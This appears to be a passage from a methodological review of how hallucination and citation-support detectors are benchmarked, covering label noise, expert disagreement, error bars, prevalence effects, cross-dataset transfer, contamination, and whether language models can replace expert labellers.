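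Labels from dissenting workers lowered accuracy less than random flips did. The three judges lost only about two points, although the formula for random mistakes predicts a loss of about seven. Chen and colleagues suggest that people disagree mainly about hard answers, where the detectors already made mistakes in both directions. Shared mistakes again hid some of the label noise, but they raised the three judges' scores by about the same amount and didn't change their ranking.

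Noise in the training data lowered scores less. The fine-tuned model's F1 on clean test labels fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. Scores for the two judges that used labelled examples barely changed, presumably because the judges needed so few examples.

### When experts disagree about the claim

The formulas assume that every claim has a right answer, but good experts disagree about some claims. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares judging these claims to tossing a coin. If three out of five experts choose one label, another expert should match that majority about 60% of the time. The chance of that expert matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 such claims is about 1 in 60,000. If nine out of ten experts agree on each claim, the chance is 99%.

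Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend separate scores for items with different levels of agreement between labellers. They did this for MNLI, a large entailment dataset in which five people labelled each pair of texts. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent.

| Model | 3 of 5 labellers agree | 4 of 5 agree | All 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 61 | 78 | 89 |
| Mistral Large | 59 | 75 | 87 |
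| Llama 3.1 | 55 | 68 | 75 |
| Mistral | 50 | 63 | 69 |

The best model beats the worst by 20 points where everyone agrees, but by 11 where only three do. The models' ranking happens to stay the same here. Elangovan and colleagues found that it could reverse on chest X-rays, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 appearing better than Gemini 3 on the most disputed images.

They also compared models with three radiologists who had not helped to label the X-rays. When all five labellers agreed about whether an image showed a medical device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, the radiologists were right 98% of the time and Gemini 3 was right 72% of the time. When the labellers split three to two, the radiologists scored 67% and Gemini 3 scored 62%, so the model looked almost as good as the specialists on disputed images.

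Their enlarged-heart example is weaker. Gemini 3 was two F1 points behind the radiologists overall and 35 points behind on the undisputed images. But only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, and the accuracies were much closer, at 91% and 98%. The coin-toss model is also rough. When four of the five labellers agreed about a device, it predicts that a radiologist will be right 80% of the time, but the three radiologists averaged 90%, possibly because a single dissenting vote can be a slip rather than a sign of doubt.

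A detector that does well on claims where experts agree probably has some real ability, and a large gap between detectors on those claims is stronger evidence of a difference than the same gap would be on disputed claims. But a high score on agreed claims is little evidence of how well the detector handles disputed ones. ExpertQA has only one expert label per claim, so its labels cannot separate agreed claims from disputed ones.

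### When there are too few claims

Even with perfect labels, chance can shift a detector's score on a small test by several points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy *A* measured on *n* independent items as √(*A*(1 − *A*) ÷ *n*). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For an accuracy of 0.80 on 100 claims, the standard error is 0.04, so the interval runs from about 72% to 88%, or eight points either way. With 1,000 claims, it extends about 2.5 points either way.

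Balanced accuracy is less certain because the rare class counts for half of it. In the earlier example of 100 claims, the detector caught 10 of the 20 unsupported ones and had a balanced accuracy of 0.70. The same method gives an interval of about 11 points either way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals are usually too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, so the real uncertainty may be larger than 11 points.

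Claims from the same answer are not independent, because a detector that does poorly on the topic may get several of them wrong. This increases the standard error by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between results within an answer. ExpertQA has 5.79 claims per answer, so a correlation of 0.2 would make the standard error 40% larger. Miller found a threefold increase on a reading test with many questions about each passage. In Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, the score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they all came from ten templates.

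Testing two detectors on the same claims gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores, because they tend to make mistakes on the same claims. Suppose both scores have standard errors of four points and a correlation of 0.5. The interval for the difference is then about eight points either way, instead of eleven with separate samples. More claims would narrow the interval further but would not correct errors in the labels. If 10% of labels were wrong at random, a perfect detector would score 0.90 even on a million claims.

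### When unsupported claims are rarer in use

Precision, the share of a detector's flags that are right, depends on what proportion of claims are unsupported. The table shows results for a detector that correctly classifies 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones.

| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 0.50 |
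| 100 | 80 | 180 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 0.08 |

The detector's balanced accuracy is 0.80 in every row. But if its precision was 0.80 on a test with equal classes, such as AttributionBench, it would be much lower in practice if only one claim in ten was unsupported. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a real detector with an average precision of 0.955 on two datasets where at least 82% of items were positive. On a third dataset, with 10.5% positives, its precision was 0.183. A calculation from the detector's error rates and the share of positives predicted 0.177.

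*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports the same problem with tools that look for invented entries in reference lists. If 2% of references are invented, only about 16% of the flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best independent tool, would be right. It catches fewer than half of the invented references but rarely flags a real one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches 92% but wrongly flags 16% of the real ones, so its precision would be about 10%. The ranking by precision barely changes as the share of invented references varies from 1 to 5%, because it depends on the ratio of the rate at which a tool catches invented references to the rate at which it flags real ones. Rankings by accuracy can change, since a detector that flags few references scores better when nearly all of them are real.

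The share of bad answers can also distort comparisons within one benchmark. Chen and colleagues report that every detector they tested did worse on TRIVIA+'s long texts. The plain LLM judge's F1 fell from 0.712 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000. But the share of unfaithful answers also fell, from 40% to 28%. Even with the same error rates at both lengths, the judge's F1 would have fallen by about nine points because of this change, which is the entire drop. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504, far more than the change in share can explain, so long texts seem to be harder for it.

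## Does a detector that does well on one benchmark do well on others?

A detector that does well on one benchmark often does not do well on others. In an audit of eight automatic scorers, an entailment model came first on one dataset of cited answers and did little better than guessing on another. Detectors with nearly the same average score can also flag quite different claims, which matters when comparing AI systems with them. The labelled answers are also getting old, and some test items may have leaked into the training data of newer detectors.

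### Eight scorers on five datasets

Ding and colleagues used the 1,610 test claims from the four main sources of AttributionBench, including ExpertQA. They added 2,150 claims from HAGRID, a separate set of long answers that cite short quotations. None of the eight scorers needs a prompt:

- **Word overlap** is the number of words that the claim and the evidence share, divided by the number of different words in the two together.
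- **MiniLM** and **MPNet** are small models that turn each text into a list of numbers. The score measures how similar the two lists are.
- **The blend** is a weighted average of word overlap and the MiniLM score.
- **BERTScore** matches the two texts word by word, using a language model's representation of each word in its context.
- **Two entailment models** differ in their training data. One learned from general sentence pairs, and the other also from FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia.
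- **MiniCheck** is the checker that Tang and colleagues trained for this job.

The table gives AUROC, for which guessing scores 0.5.

| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 |
| MiniLM | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 |
| MPNet | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.618 | 0.750 |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 |
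| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.838 | 0.569 | 0.793 |
| Entailment, general | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | 0.800 |
| Entailment, FEVER | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 |

None of the eight scorers "transfers" under the audit's rule, which requires a scorer to stay within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on every dataset. The general entailment model is the best on AttributedQA and the worst on LFQA, where BERTScore leads. Of the 28 possible pairs of scorers, 23 change order between the two datasets.

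The rule is strict, and MiniCheck comes fairly close to passing. Its AUROC is within 0.06 of the best scorer's on all four AttributionBench sources. Its gap to BERTScore on LFQA could be due to chance, but its shortfall of 0.055 on Stanford-GenSearch is harder to explain that way. Someone willing to accept an AUROC up to 0.1 below the best could use MiniCheck on all four sources.

ExpertQA is hard for every scorer. MPNet, which does best there, mostly measures whether two texts share a topic, and it would probably give a high score to a claim that contradicts the evidence. Because it beats both entailment models and MiniCheck, we can learn very little from the ranking on that dataset. Ding and colleagues tried three more scorers, which also scored between 0.58 and 0.60.

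### Choosing a scorer in advance

Someone with a new dataset and no labels might simply take the scorer with the best average on existing datasets. To test this, Ding and colleagues set aside one of the four AttributionBench sources, chose the scorer with the best average on the other three, and ran it on the one they had set aside. The loss is the difference between its score and the best score that any of the eight achieved there. These are the results for each dataset, worked out from the scores above:

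| Dataset set aside | Scorer chosen from the other three | Its score | Best score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | Entailment, general | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

Choosing a scorer by past averages led to an average loss of 0.172. Always using the general entailment model would have lost only 0.112, even with its very poor performance on LFQA. A more cautious rule, which picks the scorer with the smallest worst-case loss on the other three datasets, made the same four choices.

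Four datasets are very few, and LFQA, with only 168 test claims, accounts for more than half of the total loss. Always using MiniCheck would have lost 0.044 on average, but nobody could have known that before seeing all four results. The audit's second panel, which covers eight LLM-AggreFact datasets and excludes ExpertQA and LFQA, gives MiniCheck some independent support. Four scorers came first on at least one of these datasets, and the general entailment model ranged from 0.494 to 0.946. MiniCheck lost 0.015 on average and at most 0.099. A checker trained for the task therefore looks like a reasonable default, but it still needs testing on labelled claims from the new dataset.

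### Why the entailment model collapsed

LFQA's answers are long explanations, so length is the obvious suspect. The audit rules out the simplest versions of that idea:

- **Long answers.** HAGRID's claims are about as long as LFQA's, and the same entailment model was the best scorer there.
- **Cut-off evidence.** Doubling the model's input limit from 256 to 512 tokens left its LFQA score almost unchanged, at 0.527.
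- **Evidence length alone.** Among claims with 89 to 180 words of evidence, the model scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA. Within LFQA, longer evidence lowered its score by only 0.06, compared with a fall of 0.37 from AttributedQA to LFQA.

Long evidence could still be part of the cause, because a model trained on pairs of sentences may fail to combine facts from many places. LFQA's evidence averages 321 words in 14 sentences, while HAGRID's consists of short quotations. But the model did almost as badly on ExpertQA, where the evidence averages only 174 words. The problem also lies with this particular model, since the FEVER-trained one scored 0.720 on LFQA and MiniCheck scored 0.852.

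### A language model as the scorer

Ding and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 a sample of 60 supported and 60 unsupported claims from each source and asked it to rate from 0 to 1 how fully the evidence supports each claim. The model returned no usable number for 72 of the 480 claims, and the saved data do not show whether it refused, ran out of space or failed for another reason. The table therefore includes a second calculation that gives each of those claims a neutral 0.5.

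| Dataset | Opus 4.8, scored claims only | Opus 4.8, missing scores set to 0.5 | Best of the eight scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.904 |
| LFQA | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.794 | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| ExpertQA | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.618 |

The judge's performance did not drop sharply on any benchmark, but it cost about a hundred times as much as the other scorers. Its largest lead is on ExpertQA, though that score rests on only 102 claims. A stronger model may well find support that the small scorers miss. The judge came second on LFQA, which may be partly because the researchers cut the evidence to 1,500 characters (roughly 250 words), and LFQA's evidence is usually longer.

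### Equal scores, different verdicts

Ding and colleagues' audit concerns single claims and did not test whether a poor choice of scorer would also rank AI systems incorrectly. Godbole and Jia (2025) had looked at this in *Verify with Caution*, using five detectors from the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck. They used the benchmark's development data and split RAGTruth into its four parts, which made 14 datasets.

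GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. To compare their flags, the researchers divided the number of claims that both detectors flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The result was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. If two detectors flag 100 claims each, 50% means they share about 67. A developer who reads the flagged claims to find a system's errors would therefore see different ones depending on the detector.

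The two detectors had the same balanced accuracy on ExpertQA but nearly opposite patterns of error. The last row below assumes that 20 of every 100 claims are unsupported, as in the ExpertQA part of LLM-AggreFact's test set.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims passed | 68% | About 53% |
| Unsupported claims caught | 53% | About 68% |
| Claims flagged per 100 | 36 | 51 |

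One detector flagged 36% of claims and the other flagged 51%, so using either share as the error rate would overstate the experts' figure of 20%.

### Comparing systems with a detector

Let *f* be the share of a system's claims that are unsupported, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *w* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. Then

share flagged = *f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *w*

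If *c* and *w* are the same for two systems, the detector multiplies the real difference between them by *c* − *w*. For GPT-4 Turbo on ExpertQA, *c* − *w* is 0.53 − 0.32 = 0.21, so a real difference of ten points would appear as about two. Given enough claims, the detector would still rank the two systems in the right order.

The detector can rank systems in the wrong order because *c* and *w* depend on how a system writes. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by how many of their adjacent word pairs also appear in the document. In summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the document's wording. They also wrongly rejected supported claims more often when those claims paraphrased the document. Suppose system A copies heavily and 15% of its claims are unsupported, while system B paraphrases and only 10% of its claims are unsupported.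 If the detector catches half of A's unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of its supported ones, it flags 16% of A's claims. If it catches 80% of B's unsupported claims but wrongly flags 30% of its supported ones, it flags 35% of B's claims, so B looks worse even though a smaller share of its claims is unsupported.

Real detectors also distort error rates, though by less than in that invented example. On one set of news summaries in RAGTruth, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the error rate of small models by 7.3 points and that of large models by 0.8. On TofuEval-MediaSum, all five detectors had balanced accuracies of 68 to 72%, but some underestimated every system's error rate and others overestimated it. The errors grow when a whole answer is counted as wrong because of one bad claim. In the worst case on TofuEval-MediaSum, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate by 12.9 points for claims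 and 29.8 points for whole summaries.

Godbole and Jia report that GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 26% of system pairs and the larger MiniCheck model was wrong on 20%. They counted a detector as wrong if it found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels showed. No detector significantly preferred a system that the labels showed to be significantly worse. That is reassuring, but each dataset had at most six systems, and most were too similar for the labels to separate. Using some labelled claims from the new setting to choose the threshold consistently reduced the errors in estimated rates.

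Vectara, which sells a hallucination detector called HHEM, ranks language models by the share of their summaries that HHEM flags. In one version of the ranking, HHEM flagged 3.3% of summaries from the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 13.6% from the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro. The stronger model may add more unsupported material, or it may paraphrase more and trigger more false flags. Finding out which would require human labels on both models' summaries. Rates from different detectors are even harder to compare, so *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns against comparing published rates of unsupported citations across studies.

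### Are the errors of newer systems harder to detect?

ExpertQA's answers come from the 2023 versions of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and for more than a third of them the system looked for sources only after writing the answer. Current research agents search as they work and, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), draw on hundreds of web sources for one report. Newer benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Chen and colleagues argue that a benchmark is only as relevant as the models whose answers it contains, but their TRIVIA+ benchmark, published in 2026, uses answers from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model from 2024.

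FaithBench is usually cited as evidence that newer errors are harder to catch. It contains summaries that ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote of 75 articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tests the same detectors on FaithBench and three older datasets. The figures are balanced accuracies in percent for whole summaries. The three general models all received the same prompt.

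| Detector | AggreFact (models before ChatGPT) | RAGTruth (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and others) | TofuEval-MeetingBank (GPT-3.5 and others) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.3 | 81.6 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |

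The drop on FaithBench is large, but FaithBench uses articles on which existing detectors disagreed most about the summaries. When detectors disagree, some of them must be wrong, so this selection lowers their scores. The detectors used for the selection included HHEM and GPT-4o, the latter with a different prompt. AggreFact and RAGTruth did not select articles this way, and the scores of four of the five detectors differed by less than three points between them, even though RAGTruth includes newer models. FaithBench therefore shows that modern models produce some hard cases, but not that a typical error has become harder to catch.

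A better-controlled comparison comes from research outside attribution. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, then judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The researchers compared how well judges caught errors using only questions that every model had got wrong at least once. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. The two Qwen models may also share some mistakes, but nearly all judges showed the same trend.

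This probably carries over to factuality, where a detector has to detect that a confident, coherent statement is false. It is less clear that it carries over to support, because a judge that has the source can look for the claim there instead of working out the answer. The judge can still miss subtle changes. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists altered quantities, reversed causes and reordered events among the faults of model-written summaries, all of which keep most of the source's wording.

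Agent records are harder to check because a detector has to follow instructions, tool calls and results over many steps. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), the best models judged only 72.4% of English agent records and 64.6% of Chinese ones correctly. Those scores reflect both a harder task and newer errors. Detectors have also improved, so a direct comparison of older and newer errors would need old and new systems to answer the same questions and the same people to label both sets of answers.

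### Test items in the training data

A detector can also do well on a benchmark because it was trained on the same material, which is most harmful when that material includes the labels. When Tamber and colleagues openly gave o3-mini the human labels for the nine other summaries of the same FaithBench article, its balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. A detector trained on such labels might gain in the same way, and its score would then be a poor guide to its performance on new documents.

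Training a detector on one part of a dataset and testing it on another is legitimate, but a high score may not carry over to other datasets. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested detectors that use a language model's internal activity and found that they did no better than chance outside the dataset they were trained on. Training on a benchmark's own data does not guarantee a high score on that benchmark either. HHEM-2.1-Open was trained partly on RAGTruth's training set but scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries.

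Training on only a benchmark's source documents is less serious. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* considers it likely that many language models have trained on the news articles in CNN/DailyMail and XSum, which underlie two of LLM-AggreFact's datasets. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) acknowledges the same possibility for its own documents, but argues that it matters little because the test measures whether an answer keeps to the supplied text, regardless of what the model learned in training. That argument is weaker for a detector, because one that has trained on an article may accept a true detail missing from the extract it was given, which is the mistake a test of support should expose.

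Outsiders can rarely check for leakage. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that the usual tests look for signs of memorised text, but developers of reasoning models do not release the reasoning they trained on. Using new questions helps only partly. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) compared fact-checks written by six language models with those written by people. The models' evidence overlapped less with the human articles for claims from late 2025 than for claims in an older benchmark, but some overlap remained. *HalluLens* (2025) generates new test questions for each evaluation, which is easy for short factual questions but not for claims that need an expert's label.

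ExpertQA has been public since 2023, so newer models could have been trained on its labels. Models that had memorised many of them should score far above 60% on the original labels, and the detectors tested up to October 2025 did not. Leakage is therefore a small concern for those results, but a sudden jump in a later model's score would be a reason to check for it.

### Which scores can be compared

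Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reviewed hallucination benchmarks and conclude that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together. They sort the benchmarks along three lines:

- **Provenance** is how the errors came about. Natural errors arise in ordinary use. Semi-natural ones are real model errors that researchers provoked, for instance by withholding the text needed to answer. Synthetic ones are planted. Planted errors can be far easier to find, and Chen and colleagues trained a detector that reached an F1 of 99.6% on them but 66 to 69% on natural ones.
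- **Typology** is what the labels distinguish. FaithBench has a separate label, "benign", for details that are true but missing from the article. A benchmark with two labels has to put such details in one class or the other.
- **Granularity** is the unit that gets a label, such as a phrase, a claim or a whole answer.

A detector's score can change with the benchmark's granularity even if its verdicts stay the same. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, and an answer with six claims is flagged if any of its claims is. If the mistakes are independent, the detector will flag 47% of fully supported answers, because 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53. The scoring rule also affects the scores of detectors that mark the faulty phrase. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which a single prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks characters, words,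 names or sentences.

They consider two scores directly comparable only if the benchmarks are similar enough in all these respects, in their mix of claims and in how they turn a detector's output into a verdict. A score for whole legal answers from Magesh and colleagues' study could therefore not be compared directly with one for sentences in ExpertQA. The ExpertQA parts of AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact are much more similar. Both use natural errors, sentences as the unit and the same two classes, but they differ in how they select claims, how common unsupported claims are and which measure they use. It is reasonable to make a rough comparison of their two results of about 60, but not to draw conclusions from a gap of two or three points.

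## How can expert labels be improved, and can models replace experts?

Language models can do some of the work of trained general labellers, but the evidence that they can replace specialists is weak. On a small sample from ExpertQA, two strong models matched the expert's label on only about six claims in ten. Either the models or the labels could be wrong, and finding out which would take more expert labels. For now, it is safer to use models to supplement a small number of good expert labels.

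### Two models that agree with each other

Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label 160 claims, 40 from each of AttributionBench's four main sources. Each model received the question, the claim and the evidence, and could call a claim "attributable" only if the evidence supported all of its factual content. The models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47).

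The two models matched the human labels 93% and 88% of the time on AttributedQA's short factual claims, but 58% and 63% of the time on ExpertQA. With 40 claims, chance alone could move either ExpertQA figure by about 15 points.

If the two classes were about equally common, these kappas imply that both models disagreed with the human label on about 36 of the 160 claims. If all the labels were correct and the models' mistakes were independent, the expected number would be about 11.

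One explanation is that the models share a bias because they learned from similar text. Both may accept a passage because it covers the right topic, or reject a claim because they do not allow for background knowledge that any chemist would have. The other explanation is that many of the human labels are poor, which is plausible for ExpertQA, where at least 21 of 50 "not attributable" labels failed an earlier review. Some experts had also read more of the page than the models received, in which case the experts and the models could both be right about the text they saw.

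Ding and colleagues conclude that agreement between models is not evidence that the models' labels are valid, and they would use such labels only as a supplement, on short factual claims. That is sensible, but a model that disagrees with doubtful labels is not necessarily wrong.

To tell these explanations apart, new specialists would have to label the claims without seeing the old labels or the models' verdicts. They would need the same text as the models and a mix of disputed and undisputed claims. If they mostly agreed with the models on the disputed claims, the old labels would be wrong. If they mostly agreed with the old labels, the models would share a bias, and if they were split, the claims would be ambiguous. Giving some of them the complete page would show how much the missing text matters.

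### A third judge

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) ran part of such a check in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a series of shared tests for search systems. In 2024, 45 systems answered questions taken from Bing's search logs, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. GPT-4o and judges trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) each decided whether the first passage cited for each sentence gave full, partial or no support. For some questions the judges worked from scratch, and for others they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it. The kappas below were calculated from the published counts.

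| | Labelled from scratch | Edited GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 22 | 14 |
| Pairs of sentence and passage | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Judge and GPT-4o agree | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Judge chose "no support" | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4o chose "no support" | 18% | 19% |

Seeing a suggested label probably made the judges more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. The questions also differed, so some of the rise may come from easier ones.

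Thakur and colleagues then took 537 pairs on which the judge and GPT-4o had disagreed, and another person labelled them afresh.

| The new label matched | Originally labelled from scratch | Originally edited |
|---|---|---|
| The NIST judge's | 31% | 37% |
| GPT-4o's | 51% | 52% |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

Someone choosing among the three labels at random would agree with the judge a third of the time and with GPT-4o equally often, so on pairs labelled from scratch, the new labeller agreed with the NIST judges no more often than chance. Even when a judge had seen GPT-4o's label and overruled it, the new labeller agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the judge.

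Checking only disagreements inflates a model's measured accuracy, but it does not bias this comparison, because where the NIST judge and GPT-4o gave the same label, a third labeller would agree with both or with neither. GPT-4o matched the new labeller 20 points more often than the NIST judges did on the 44% of pairs in dispute, so its lead over all the pairs labelled from scratch would be about nine points.

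Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can be a reliable alternative for judging support. But the result depends on one person's standard. The new labeller called half of the disputed sentences fully supported, while the NIST judges had most often chosen "no support" and GPT-4o "partial support". A stricter person might have agreed more with the NIST judges. Llama 3.1 405B also agreed more with GPT-4o, but two language models given the same prompt may well make the same mistakes.

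The NIST judges and GPT-4o tended to make different mistakes. The judges overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes accepted a claim that they may have known from memory. GPT-4o missed details late in a sentence, confused police with security specialists, and chose "partial support" when the passage only had a similar theme. A model could catch many of the judges' mistakes, but someone who knows the field would be better at noticing when similar terms are confused.

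GPT-4o ranked whole systems much as the NIST judges did, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Its labels for single sentences would often differ from the judges', though they may be no worse. These results don't show that it could replace a doctor or a chemist, because the NIST judges were trained assessors working on questions of general interest.

### A test for replacing a labeller

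Experts do not always agree with one another, so it would be unfair to demand that a model match every expert label. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set a different standard, which is whether the model represents a group of labellers about as well as one of its own members does. The test has five steps:

1. At least three people and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100.
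2. The researchers set one person aside, say Anna. For each item, they work out what share of the other people gave the model's label and what share gave Anna's.
3. They find the share of items on which the model did at least as well as Anna, *ρ*(model), and the share on which Anna did at least as well as the model, *ρ*(Anna). Ties count towards both.
4. They test whether *ρ*(model) is significantly greater than *ρ*(Anna) − *ε*, where *ε* is an allowance for the time and money that the model saves.
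5. They repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose there are 100 claims. The model does better than Anna on 8, Anna does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Then *ρ*(model) is 0.88 and *ρ*(Anna) is 0.92. Calderon and colleagues suggest an *ε* of 0.2 for experts, so if Anna is an expert, *ρ*(model) has to be clearly above 0.72 for the model to beat her, and it is. For crowd workers they suggest 0.1, which raises the threshold to 0.82. With only 100 claims, 0.88 is not far enough above 0.82 for the model to beat Anna if she is a crowd worker.

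The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more, but mistakes may matter most in the fields that need experts. Researchers can choose a stricter value of *ε*, and the choice largely determines whether a model passes. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when *ε* was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with the suggested values. The SummEval dataset includes ratings of whether a summary is consistent with its source, which is close to rating whether the source supports it. Most models failed on that rating. The small Mistral 7B passed, apparently because people had given 89% of the summaries the top score and Mistral also gave mostly top scores. A detector that approves nearly everything poses the same problem, and Calderon and colleagues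 offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

ExpertQA has only one label per claim, so the standard test can't be used on it. In a variant for such datasets, non-experts also label the claims, and the model passes if it matches the expert better than they do. This is easy if the non-experts label poorly. The variant also assumes that the expert's label is correct, which is in doubt here.

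*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people label every item. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much agreement falls. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall no lower than 0.56 with the model's labels included. The test repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, and the model passes if it stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

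Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 recent models passed the test in 35% of model-dataset pairings, or in 47% when each used its best prompt. One image dataset has correct answers from another source, which allowed a check on the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

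About 100 items are often enough for the test, but Omar and colleagues advise against using it if agreement between the human labelers (alpha) is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can then pass. They also point out that no test based on human labels can remove a bias that the people and the model share.

To run this test on ExpertQA, researchers would need two more expert labels for each of about 100 claims. At the original pace of 2.4 minutes per claim and $15 an hour, the labeling would take eight hours and cost $120, but the specialists would be hard to find. A hundred claims spread over 32 fields would also leave about three per field, too few to show whether a model can replace experts in some fields but not others.

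### Combining a few expert labels with many automatic ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use models and experts together. A model labels everything, experts label a random sample, and the difference between them on the sample corrects the model's overall figure:

corrected share = model's share on all claims − (model's share on the sample − experts' share on the sample)

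Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of the 10,000 claims its chatbot made last month lack support. A detector flags 24% of them. Experts then label 200 claims chosen at random:

| | Detector passes | Detector flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: supported | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Experts: unsupported | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The detector flags 22% of the sample as unsupported, while the experts find 20% unsupported. Subtracting this two-point overestimate gives a corrected share of 24 − 2 = 22%.

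The 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(*D* ÷ *n* + *F* ÷ *N*) either way. Here *n* is the number of claims with expert labels (200), *N* is the number with automatic labels (10,000), *D* is the variance of the difference between the detector's and the experts' verdicts, and *F* is the variance of the detector's verdicts. The detector and the experts disagree on 16 of the 200 claims, so *D* is about 0.08. *F* is about 0.18. The interval is therefore 4.0 percentage points either way, compared with 5.5 from the 200 expert labels alone. Without the detector, the hospital would need about 385 expert labels to get the same precision.

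The gain disappears once the detector disagrees with the experts on about 16% of claims, because the variance of the experts' own verdicts is 0.16 when 20% of claims are unsupported. A detector with the error rates that GPT-4 Turbo showed on ExpertQA would disagree with them on about 35%. Using it would widen the interval to 7.9 points, so the hospital would do better to ignore it.

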